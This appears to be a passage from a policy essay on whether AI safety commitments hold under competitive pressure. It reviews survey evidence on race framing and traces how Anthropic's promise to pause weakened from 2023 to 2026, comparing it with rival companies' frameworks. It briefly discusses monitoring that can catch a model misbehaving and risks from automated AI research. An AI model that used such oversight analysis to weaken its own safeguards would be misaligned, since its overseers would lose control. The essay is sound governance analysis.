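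The United States did not restart its own program when it learned that the Soviet Union had been cheating for almost twenty years. It spent more on defence instead, and some of that work came close to breaking the ban, as when the CIA built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet in the late 1990s. Nixon's reasons for giving up the weapons had never depended on Soviet compliance, so they still applied after the cheating was discovered.

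The convention gave neither side a way to check whether the other was complying. The Americans could not prove that they had stopped, because an empty laboratory in Maryland did not rule out weapons work at a company in another state, and the Soviet Union could cheat on a vast scale until one of its own directors left. Inspections like those in later arms agreements might still have missed violations, since a fermenter for vaccines can also grow weapons, and Alibek's staff were practised at hiding things. But without inspections, Soviet scientists who wanted to know whether the Americans had stopped had to rely on the KGB and on officials whose budgets depended on the answer.

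## What surveys, experiments and interviews show

AI researchers can be asked directly whether a close Chinese rival would change what they are willing to build, whereas historians had to infer what nuclear physicists and Soviet biologists believed about their rivals from letters, hearings and interviews given decades later. Pollsters have asked the American public a similar question. Surveys of researchers have covered military work, risk and whether AGI is inevitable, but have hardly touched on rivals.

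### The public and AI weapons

Gallup came closest to a direct test when it surveyed 3,128 American adults online between 25 April and 5 May 2025, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 39 percent supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48 percent opposed it. When Gallup asked people to suppose that other nations developed such weapons first, support rose to 53 percent and opposition fell to 32 percent. Strong support rose from 12 to 25 percent.

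In Vigers and Lall's paraphrase, the second question was about "other nations". Axios names China in its headline, but a respondent might have been thinking of Russia. The other nations in the question were also ahead, which is more alarming than a rival that is catching up. Gallup seems to have asked the same people both questions. If so, someone who had just said no then heard a reason to say yes, and could probably guess what the pollster was looking for. Gallup could have avoided this by asking each person only one version of the question, chosen at random.

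Brookings, a Washington think tank, had used the same approach in an August 2018 survey of 2,000 American internet users. It first asked "Should AI technologies be developed for warfare?" and then repeated the question, adding "if we know adversaries already are developing them". Support rose from 30 to 45 percent and opposition fell from 39 to 25 percent. About three in ten were unsure both times, so the net gain in support seems to have come more from opponents than from the undecided.

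America's New Majority Project, a partisan polling group, asked about AI in general. The share of people who wanted policies to develop it as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33 percent, after they had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. The shifts in the three polls were 14, 15 and 14 points. The questions were so different that the close match is probably partly luck, but it suggests that roughly one American in seven changes sides when a pollster mentions a rival. All three pollsters seem to have asked first without mentioning a rival, so their polls may all exaggerate the effect in the same way.

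The respondents in these polls were all members of the public who had made no safety commitment and would lose nothing by changing their answer. The polls therefore measure how race framing affects opinion, not whether a commitment survives.

Other answers in the Gallup survey show that people can believe in a race and still want limits. In Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and only 9 percent preferred speed. Since 85 percent thought that a global competition for the most advanced AI was under way, at least 65 percent held both views. Gallup's question about rules mentioned slower development, but not the possibility that another country might then pull ahead. When America's New Majority Project raised that possibility, only a third of its respondents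 chose maximum speed.

People also respond differently when a limit would bind the rival too. Researchers at the University of Maryland asked 1,202 American adults about a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, after giving them arguments on both sides. One argument against it was that limits on America and its allies could give an advantage to enemies who used such weapons. Between 60 and 64 percent found the arguments against the treaty convincing, but 74 percent still backed it. This is consistent with the Gallup result, because someone can want America to match a rival's weapons and still prefer that neither country had them. Fermi took much the same view of the hydrogen bomb in 1949. Trust is a bigger obstacle, since 74 percent of people polled by America's New Majority Project did not expect the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI.

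Officials and officers are closer to such decisions than the public. Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, reports on a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, with the Future of Life Institute. The 111 respondents included former under secretaries and retired generals (Institute for Security and Technology, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). They ranked misuse of AI by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons, as the most important threat to American national security (Institute for Security and Technology, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*). The ranking doesn't measure how much safety they would give up to avoid that threat.

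### Engineers and Pentagon work before ChatGPT

The first surveys of AI professionals on a related subject followed the 2018 protests at Google over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for image recognition. The press described a rift between Silicon Valley and the military. To find out whether the protesters were typical, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed AI professionals at American companies between March and May 2020. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reported that 38 percent felt positive about working on AI projects funded by the Defense Department, nearly 40 percent were neutral, and less than a quarter were negative.

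Aiken and colleagues listed nine factors, including an increased threat to the United States from foreign adversaries, and asked which would make people more willing to work on a Defense Department AI contract. Among those who already felt positive about such work, 40 percent chose the increased threat, compared with 9 percent (three out of 33) of those who felt negative. In the negative group, 45 percent said they would be more willing if the project had no combat use.

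These answers suggest that a foreign threat makes willing people more eager but rarely persuades those who object. If the same is true of safety commitments, the researchers who care most about a limit would be the last to drop it. But three people are a small sample, and people are poor judges of what would change their minds. Hans Bethe thought a war might change his mind about the hydrogen bomb, but a new design did more to sway him.

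CSET's survey also included an experiment in which each person read one of five descriptions of a Defense Department contract, chosen at random. Two contracts were for predicting extreme weather to help with disaster relief and two were for augmented-reality headsets for soldiers, with one of each pair purely American and the other involving allies. The fifth was for office administration. Of the people who read about the American disaster-relief project, 86 percent were willing to work on it, compared with 42 percent for the American headset project. Involving allies made no significant difference. None of the descriptions mentioned an adversary, so the experiment did not test the effect of one. Each group had only 19 to 27 people, so the experiment could reliably detect only very large differences, of about 40 points or more.

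Aiken and colleagues also asked what people would do if their employer bid for the contract. Across all versions, 36 percent said they would express interest in joining the project, 24 percent would do nothing and 20 percent would avoid working on it. Few would consider resigning or protesting in public, so most refusals would leave no public record. When the contract was for the battlefield, the most common response was to avoid the project.

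The respondents trusted the Chinese government least of all the listed organisations to develop AI in the public interest, and most did not trust it at all. Only a minority trusted the American military or government. Aiken and colleagues mention that a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers found similar levels of trust. Many of these professionals therefore already accepted the premise of the lesser-evil argument, that a Chinese success would be worse than an American one, but most were still not keen on military work.

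CSET invited roughly 4,000 people, and 160 replied, a response rate of 4 percent. CSET's later summary, *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, gives 164 replies and a response rate of 1.4 percent. At either rate, so few people replied that those who did may have had unusual views.

The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, ran a larger survey from December 2020 to April 2021. The 1,178 respondents, 1.1 percent of the people approached, were software engineers in Silicon Valley, engineers at defence contractors and graduates of leading computer science departments. Two Pentagon offices paid for the work, according to the study's data plan, *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide*.

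RAND asked people how comfortable they were with different ways the military might use AI. The scenarios varied in how close to the fighting the AI would operate, how much damage it would do and how closely people would supervise it, according to a summary that UNDEF, Argentina's defence university, reproduced in *La inteligencia artificial (IA) es clave para el ejército de EEUU*. These factors do not include the enemy's identity or strength. CSET reports that 71 percent of respondents were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised.

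ExecutiveGov reported that more than 75 percent of each group also considered China and Russia serious threats to the United States. At least 46 percent of all respondents must therefore have seen both countries as serious threats and still felt uncomfortable with unsupervised lethal AI. Fear of a rival state evidently doesn't remove every objection. But someone can think China is dangerous without believing that it is about to overtake America in AI, and RAND asked about comfort, which respondents could report without giving anything up.

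Both surveys are now mainly of historical interest. They took place before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, at a time when few people outside the field had heard of AGI, and they were about military work. Engineers who dislike weapons may feel differently about delaying a commercial model.

### What researchers worry about

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a much larger and more recent survey, run by University College London, with answers from 4,260 people who had recently published papers on AI. The team invited nearly 100,000 authors and ran the survey from 20 June to 22 July 2024. About 7.6 percent of those invited started it, and about 5.3 percent finished. About a quarter of those who gave a country worked in the United States, and 77 percent of respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

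Respondents to the survey answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words, and O'Donovan and colleagues sorted 3,718 answers into categories. Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent, and 3.4 percent named existential risk. Only 0.2 percent, or about seven people, named geopolitics, the worry that AI would drive international competition or conflict. More than ten times as many named companies putting profit before the public interest.

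This makes it unlikely that fear of China dominated the thinking of ordinary AI researchers in the summer of 2024. But respondents could give only one worry, so someone quite concerned about China could still have written about jobs or fake news. A researcher who saw China's progress as a good reason to hurry might also not have thought of it as a worry about AI. The survey closed six months before DeepSeek released R1, the model that convinced many Americans that China was close.

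O'Donovan and colleagues also asked whether AGI was inevitable. Of the respondents, 51 percent agreed, 24 percent disagreed and the rest chose neither. Those who agreed were much more likely to say AI should be developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 percent, compared with 1 percent of those who disagreed). *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), an earlier report on the survey, describes a sense of technological inevitability in the field.

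The belief that AGI is inevitable is a more general form of the belief that a rival will build it anyway. Researchers who believe this may see little point in holding back, whoever they expect to build AGI first. The survey doesn't show whether the belief makes people want to hurry or whether people who already want to hurry find it convenient. It also didn't include a question about why respondents thought AGI was inevitable. If their reason is commercial competition, an agreement with China would not change their minds.

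Around 300 respondents worked in China, but O'Donovan and colleagues do not report whether their answers differed from those of other respondents. They compared answers by gender, type of employer and several attitudes, and the only country they report checking separately was the UK. The survey was only in English, which probably left out many people at Chinese companies.

### Inside the frontier companies

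Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four had left one. They were asked about using AI to do AI research, which might speed up progress so much that people could no longer follow it. Twenty considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so they had a strong reason to want limits.

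When interviewees talked about competition, they mostly described rivalry between companies. In 12 of the interviews, people said a company might keep a powerful model to itself to protect its advantage. In 10, they said it would have to release the model to satisfy investors or bring in revenue. One startup founder said the companies "need to and want to win against each other" and that holding a model back was expensive. Neither choice would require a company to stop building models.

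Field and colleagues also asked about red lines, limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if an AI system crosses them. Participants were divided. One feared that a line would block useful work if drawn too early and be useless if drawn too late. A researcher at a frontier company thought verifying that everyone was obeying the rules would be "a nightmare". Another participant objected that the more precisely a line is defined, the less it captures the danger. A former frontier researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Almost everyone preferred, or at least accepted, measures to make companies more open about their work.

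Only the worry about verification has much to do with rivals, and it applies to American companies as well as Chinese ones. The others would remain if China had no AI industry, which suggests that some researchers would resist a fixed limit even without a foreign rival. But the interviewers' script had no question about China, though it did have an optional one about an international treaty to stop AI systems from copying or improving themselves. The interviews therefore show what came to mind without prompting, not how people would have answered if asked about a Chinese lead.

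One participant who did discuss China, a professor at a university there, described Chinese AI companies as "very application oriented" and interested in making money. When the professor wrote about an intelligence explosion on Weibo, a Chinese social network, readers thought it impossible or years away. Other participants who knew Chinese research circles also reported widespread scepticism. These accounts fit the argument that China is not racing towards superintelligence, but they are only a few people's impressions from 2025.

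The interviews also show why a survey of academics can't replace one of company staff. Everyone interviewed at a frontier company said that colleagues regularly discussed AI improving itself, and several said their leaders encouraged this. Academics described the subject as professionally risky. People who believe in rapid progress also tend to leave universities for the companies. If belief in a race is similarly concentrated at the companies, the University College London survey would mostly miss it.

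Field and colleagues invited 182 people and relied partly on personal contacts, so the 25 participants are not a representative sample. One author devised the categories alone, and the team used Claude to classify some of the answers. Even so, seven current employees account for most of the systematic evidence on the views of frontier staff. Public statements, such as the one AI company employees signed in July 2026, show what the signers were willing to endorse but not what their colleagues think.

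### How close China is, and how close people think it is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of capability. By this measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In May 2026, Epoch AI separately found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, but this second comparison groups models by openness rather than by country.

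Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). "Near parity" and "seven months behind" can both be true, because the lag in time depends on how fast scores are rising. A gap of 2.7 percent is about six months if the best score rises by 5 percent a year, and seven weeks if it rises by 20 percent.

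How close China appears also depends on which American model is used for comparison. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 tests that it had chosen itself. By the count of the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 tests, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. The same results could therefore be cited to show that China had caught up or that it had not.

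A Chinese company that is close now may not be able to stay close. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing power as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, put together. The rankings also cover only models that outsiders can test. Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their most capable coding and research systems to themselves. If they are right, the published gap will become a less and less reliable measure of the real one.

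This uncertainty is a practical problem for commitments that depend on how close a competitor is. Suppose a company promises to delay a model for as long as it is at least six months ahead of China. On Epoch AI's figures, the promise would have applied at some times since 2023 and lapsed at others. A company that preferred the Stanford figure could argue, without lying, that it had almost no lead.

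Americans are more pessimistic about their country's position in AI than most of these measurements suggest. In the 2025 Gallup survey, 22 percent thought the United States was falling behind other countries in AI development, 12 percent thought it was moving ahead, 34 percent thought it was keeping pace, and 32 percent were unsure. The wording is loose, since a country can be ahead and still be losing ground, and Gallup did not ask how many months ahead or behind the country was, or about China in particular. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) describes a survey of 3,152 adults in June 2026, but its summary covers trust, training and jobs.

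None of the surveys described here reports how far behind AI researchers think China is, so we can't say whether they overestimate the threat, as physicists did with Germany, or underestimate it, as American officials did with the Soviet atomic bomb. Western experts usually say "about six months", but journalists chose which experts to ask. Researchers at frontier companies may judge the gap better because they see their own companies' unreleased models, though they can't see China's.

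### An experiment on AI researchers

No published study appears to have varied how close a rival seems and measured whether AI researchers would keep a safety commitment. No one has systematically asked Chinese researchers the equivalent question about America either. The Soviet experience with biological weapons suggests it would be useful to know whether Chinese researchers expect American companies to ignore any limit they accept.

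An experiment could have respondents read about an American company that has promised not to train a more powerful model until outside testers confirm that its monitoring can catch the current model misbehaving. The testers need six more months. Each respondent would read one of five endings, chosen at random.

| Group | Ending |
|---|---|
| A | No information about rivals |
| B | The best Chinese company is four months behind |
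| C | The best Chinese company is 14 months behind |
| D | Another American company is four months behind, and the best Chinese company is 14 months behind |
| E | The best Chinese company is 14 months behind, and the US government is pressing the company to start training now |

The first two gaps are the smallest and largest that Epoch AI has measured. In group C the company can wait six months and still be ahead, while in group B it would probably lose its lead, so comparing the two groups would show the effect of a close foreign rival. Comparing D with C would show the effect of a close commercial rival, and comparing E with C would show the effect of government pressure. A sixth group could read that the model had proved less dangerous in new tests than the company feared.

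Everyone would then say whether the company should keep its promise and whether they would personally work on the training if it began immediately. The answer options should include stopping the work altogether, which the 1945 poll of Chicago scientists left out. Respondents should also estimate the real gap between America and China, to measure perceived leads and to see whether people who already think China is close react differently.

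If the effect were as large as the 14-point shift in the Gallup poll, the researchers would need about 200 people in each group, or 1,000 for five groups, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. At CSET's response rate of 4 percent, they would have to invite 25,000 people. That is feasible for a survey of people who publish AI papers, since University College London invited four times as many, but a survey of staff at a few frontier companies would need the companies' help. An outside body would have to keep the answers confidential, because employees might not admit to their managers that they would refuse to work on a model.

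Respondents give up nothing by answering questions about an imaginary company, so the experiment should also offer a real choice. They could receive $100 and decide how much to give to an organisation that tests AI models, or they could choose whether to sign a public letter asking companies to keep such promises. Both are smaller sacrifices than delaying a model or leaving a job. Questioning the same people again after the next strong Chinese release would be closer to a real test. The researchers could then see whether those who had changed their estimate of the gap had also changed teams, withdrawn their names from the letter or started work they had said they would refuse.

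## Promises to pause in AI companies' safety policies

In September 2023, Anthropic promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop building more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind the models' capabilities. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with weaker ones. Anthropic publishes each version of the policy with a list of changes, so we can follow this commitment more closely than most others in AI.

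### The 2023 promise

The policy was a set of if-then rules. If tests showed that a model had a dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-2 for the models of the time and ASL-3 for more dangerous ones. If the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, it would pause development and deployment, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

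Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined. Anthropic (2026) explained, when it announced the rewritten policy, that it had expected some of the later safeguards, such as making models robust against misuse by states, to be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve. It had hoped that governments would see the danger by the time it reached those levels and would help. It had therefore promised to pause at a point where it might not be able to resume by itself.

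The 2023 text also had an emergency exception. Anthropic said it could imagine loosening its restrictions if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI would help to prevent it. A Chinese company that was merely close behind would not have met that description. Anthropic would consult governments before loosening the restrictions and explain its decision publicly as far as it could.

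### Changes in 2024 and 2025

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in October 2024, kept the pause but added steps before it. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic would first use temporary measures to reduce the risk. If those were inadequate, it would withdraw or delete the model. It would also pause training of any equally capable model until the required security was in place.

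The same version widened the exception, 16 months before the pause promise itself disappeared. Anthropic could now lower its required safeguards if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The developer that triggered the exception could now be an American company.

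Other changes had nothing to do with rivals. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed a few failures to follow the letter of its policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, for example, and some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company deserves some credit for reporting the delay, which nobody outside would have noticed. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking. It then doubled the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic loosened this rule because staff found it inconvenient to follow.

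In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise from version 2.1 of its policy to work out the tests for each new safety level before building models at the level below. In May, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in version 2.2, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or employees working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of people misusing a model, and that a few thieves would add little to it. That argument is reasonable for biological weapons but less reassuring for competition with China, because a stolen model could quickly eliminate a lead.

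That same month, Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 safeguards, including its filters against biological weapons, and it says their cost was reasonable. Anthropic kept this part of its 2023 promise, but doing so did not require it to stop anything.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the policy's threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It admitted that this was getting harder to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it liked. Crossing that threshold would have required the company to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals. The next threshold, for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress, required stronger security than ASL-3. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced this whole system of thresholds and requirements.

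### What replaced the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from its much stricter recommendations for the whole industry. For AI that can automate research, Anthropic recommends that developers show that even the most capable states are unlikely to steal a model and cause a catastrophe with it. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. It now publishes its own goals in a roadmap and publicly grades its progress on them, but it describes them as "not hard commitments".

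Appendix A, on competitors, contains what remains of the duty to pause and covers three scenarios. The last row of the table describes a situation that the appendix leaves out.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will very soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
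| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor is close and cannot show that its models are safe | Nothing about delay |

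"Highly capable" originally meant that a model could compress two years of AI progress into one.

The principle behind these promises is coherent. A company that is far ahead can stop without losing its lead, and if all its competitors are careful, it has no excuse for being less careful. Anthropic commits itself in the cases where delay has the smallest downside and is most likely to do some good. But when people talk about a race, they usually mean the situation in the last row.

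The revision also made uncertainty about competitors a reason for Anthropic to continue rather than a reason to stop. The old policy required the company to stop unless it had adequate safeguards or could show that a reckless competitor had changed the situation. The new one lets it continue unless there is clear or strong evidence about its competitors, which it will often lack.

The requirement that every competitor be careful is especially hard to meet, because one careless company is enough to release Anthropic from the promise. Suppose five companies are close to building a highly capable model, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of being able to show that it has contained the risk. The chance that all five can do so is about 33 percent.

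The promise to delay applies only while the company has a significant lead, and delaying shrinks that lead. If Anthropic is six months ahead, its competitors keep up their pace, and it considers a lead of less than two months insignificant, the promise requires a delay of at most four months. After that, the promise no longer applies, even if the company hasn't contained the risk. This resembles the 2013 racing model, in which the size of the leader's lead limits how much safety it can choose without falling behind.

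### Why Anthropic changed it

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, made the remark to TIME about competitors "blazing ahead" that Semafor repeated. In its policy, Anthropic describes the same worry as a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. By Anthropic's account, this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

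In its announcement, Anthropic gave three further reasons.

Anthropic had found dangerous capabilities much harder to measure than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. This difficulty is a good reason to doubt that a threshold will persuade other companies or governments to act, but a weaker reason to drop a promise to pause, because Anthropic could still decide to be cautious when it was unsure. It says it did this with its biological safeguards.

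Anthropic had also counted on government help for the higher levels, but it had not come. California, New York and the European Union had begun to require companies to publish safety frameworks, but the US federal government had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

Finally, Anthropic might be unable to meet the higher levels alone. It cited a RAND report on protecting models from theft, which describes its top security standard as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have avoided a pause by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it was sure to comply, but it says it rejected that option because it would have undermined the intention of the policy.

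### Competition with companies or with China?

These reasons are mostly about other companies. The announcement of version 3.0 never mentions China, and neither does Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which followed in July. Both refer to "developers", and the policy also refers to "competitors". The policy mentions states mainly as possible thieves of a model or as backers of people who might misuse one.

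Under Appendix A, Anthropic has a duty to delay only if no competitor of any nationality will soon have a highly capable model. OpenAI and Google are usually closer to Anthropic than the best Chinese companies are, so an American rival would normally release Anthropic from the promise before a Chinese one did. China would become decisive only if a law or an agreement made all the leading American companies stop.

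Even so, fear of China probably had an indirect influence. The belief that America is racing China is a major reason Washington favors competitiveness over regulation, and Anthropic names the political climate as one of its reasons. Amodei had published his argument that authoritarian countries would build powerful AI anyway only a month earlier, so he and his colleagues may have had China in mind without writing it into the policy. Anthropic was also in its dispute with the Pentagon that February, but it does not list military pressure among its reasons.

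The case is therefore stronger evidence about the effect of commercial competition than about the effect of a rival state. The competition was also anticipated, since no competitor had yet taken advantage of a pause by Anthropic.

### Did Anthropic break its word?

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3 A Matter of Trust*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, examines how far Anthropic broke its promises and whether it benefited from people who had relied on them. These might include employees who joined because of the policy, or critics who went easier on Anthropic than on its rivals, and revising the policy can't undo the choices they made.

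Some people had reason to think that Anthropic's promise to pause was firm. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay defending the policy change, recalled many conversations with Anthropic employees. The employees disputed that the company had ever made vaguer promises not to push AI capabilities forward, but in almost every conversation they said that the Responsible Scaling Policy was an explicit commitment and that the commenter should hold the company to it.

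Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, had argued for rewriting the policy. In the Effective Altruism Forum copy of his essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) replied that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Its text had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens.

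The commenter who had spoken to many employees exempted Karnofsky from the complaint and called his statements clear and consistent. Someone else disagreed, pointing out that Karnofsky had written a report in favour of if-then commitments. *A Matter of Trust* adds that he was not at Anthropic when it made the original promises. He can explain why the company changed its mind, but he is a less useful source on what it meant by those promises in 2023.

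Karnofsky is right that the text did not make the promise unconditional. The exceptions of 2023 and 2024 were public, and Anthropic could revise the policy. But both exceptions applied only if another developer was behaving recklessly enough to endanger the world, and Anthropic has not claimed that this had happened. It relied instead on its general power to rewrite the policy, which had no such condition, so even someone who had studied the exceptions closely could have been surprised.

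The employees may have been sincere, since a company can intend to keep a promise and still retain the power to change it. The episode suggests that staff assurances are weak evidence of what a company will do two years later.

### Versions since February 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. The three scenarios in Appendix A did not change, and version 3.4 still states that the feared situation has not yet arisen.

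| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Says that Anthropic may pause even where Appendix A does not require it; clarifies that the research threshold concerns the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Revises the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons |
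| 3.4 | 8 July | Revises the research threshold again; guarantees the full risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff |

In April, Anthropic partly filled the gap in Appendix A by adding that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances to make its models safer. The company described the addition as a clarification. It is a statement of intent, and an outsider could not show that Anthropic had failed to strongly consider a pause.

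Version 3.4 seems to have remained in force during the autumn. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found that the latest entry on Anthropic's policy page in mid-November was the August risk report. In a roadmap dated 19 October, Anthropic planned a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

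### The threshold that Anthropic says it has met

The research threshold matters most for a pause because it now defines "highly capable" in Appendix A. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company were to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress to which automated research plausibly contributed a lot. In the second case, the trend must also seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

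Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the pace, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the company had plausibly crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner, METR calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, just short of the required 2. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold. A difference of 0.03 is far too small to determine whether an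 AI company can safely continue, but a fixed threshold has to be set somewhere.

On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its public share offering, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold on its own. The announcement is evidence against the most cynical explanation for the policy's many revisions, which is that Anthropic kept redefining the threshold to avoid ever meeting it.

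Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. Under its plan, the company is to pursue ambitious security research, keep comprehensive logs of its AI development and systematically check how its models behave. Appendix A would require a delay only if Anthropic had both a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor was about to reach the same point. The first condition may not apply, because Anthropic met the threshold on the basis of a trend. According to the filing, the company was still evaluating the implications.

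The essay in which Amodei disclosed the training delay later that month describes Anthropic's own steps as voluntary actions.

### Similar clauses at other companies

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI made the promise because it feared that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for precautions.

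In the racing model's terms, OpenAI promised low enmity towards a rival it approved of. The clause does not cover a rival it distrusts, and a project run by the Chinese government would be unlikely to qualify. OpenAI also decides which American projects count as safety-conscious, and it has kept competing with Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded with safety as its stated purpose.

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the release, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

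The other developer must have built or released something dangerous. A belief that China is close would not be enough, so this clause is harder to trigger by mistake than a promise that ends when a company believes it has lost its lead. It could still be triggered fairly often. If Chinese companies release capable models without strong safeguards about seven months after the American frontier, OpenAI could consider loosening a safeguard within a year of first needing it. Keeping its safeguards stronger than the rival's would then require very little, because the rival might have almost none. The main limit on loosening would be the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

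Google DeepMind's version is much vaguer. In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, the company described some precautions as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little for society unless other developers adopted them too. It warned that its own adoption of the framework's rules might depend on whether others did the same, but did not specify which developers it meant or how many had to take part.

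In its Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing any model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce. The framework had no exception for competitors, but its definition of risk had a similar effect. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic plan, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Once a competitor has released a model that offers the same help, Meta's model no longer meets that test. A Chinese model that anyone can download could therefore weaken Meta's limit without any change to the framework's text.

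All four companies had made some of their limits depend on what other developers do. OpenAI and Meta look at what others have released, while Anthropic's promise to delay also depends on a forecast of what others will soon develop, which is harder for outsiders to examine than a released model.

### Who decides that the lead has gone

Anthropic's clause depends on what "we" believe, and in practice "we" mostly means the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment that follows. The officer also settles questions of interpretation.

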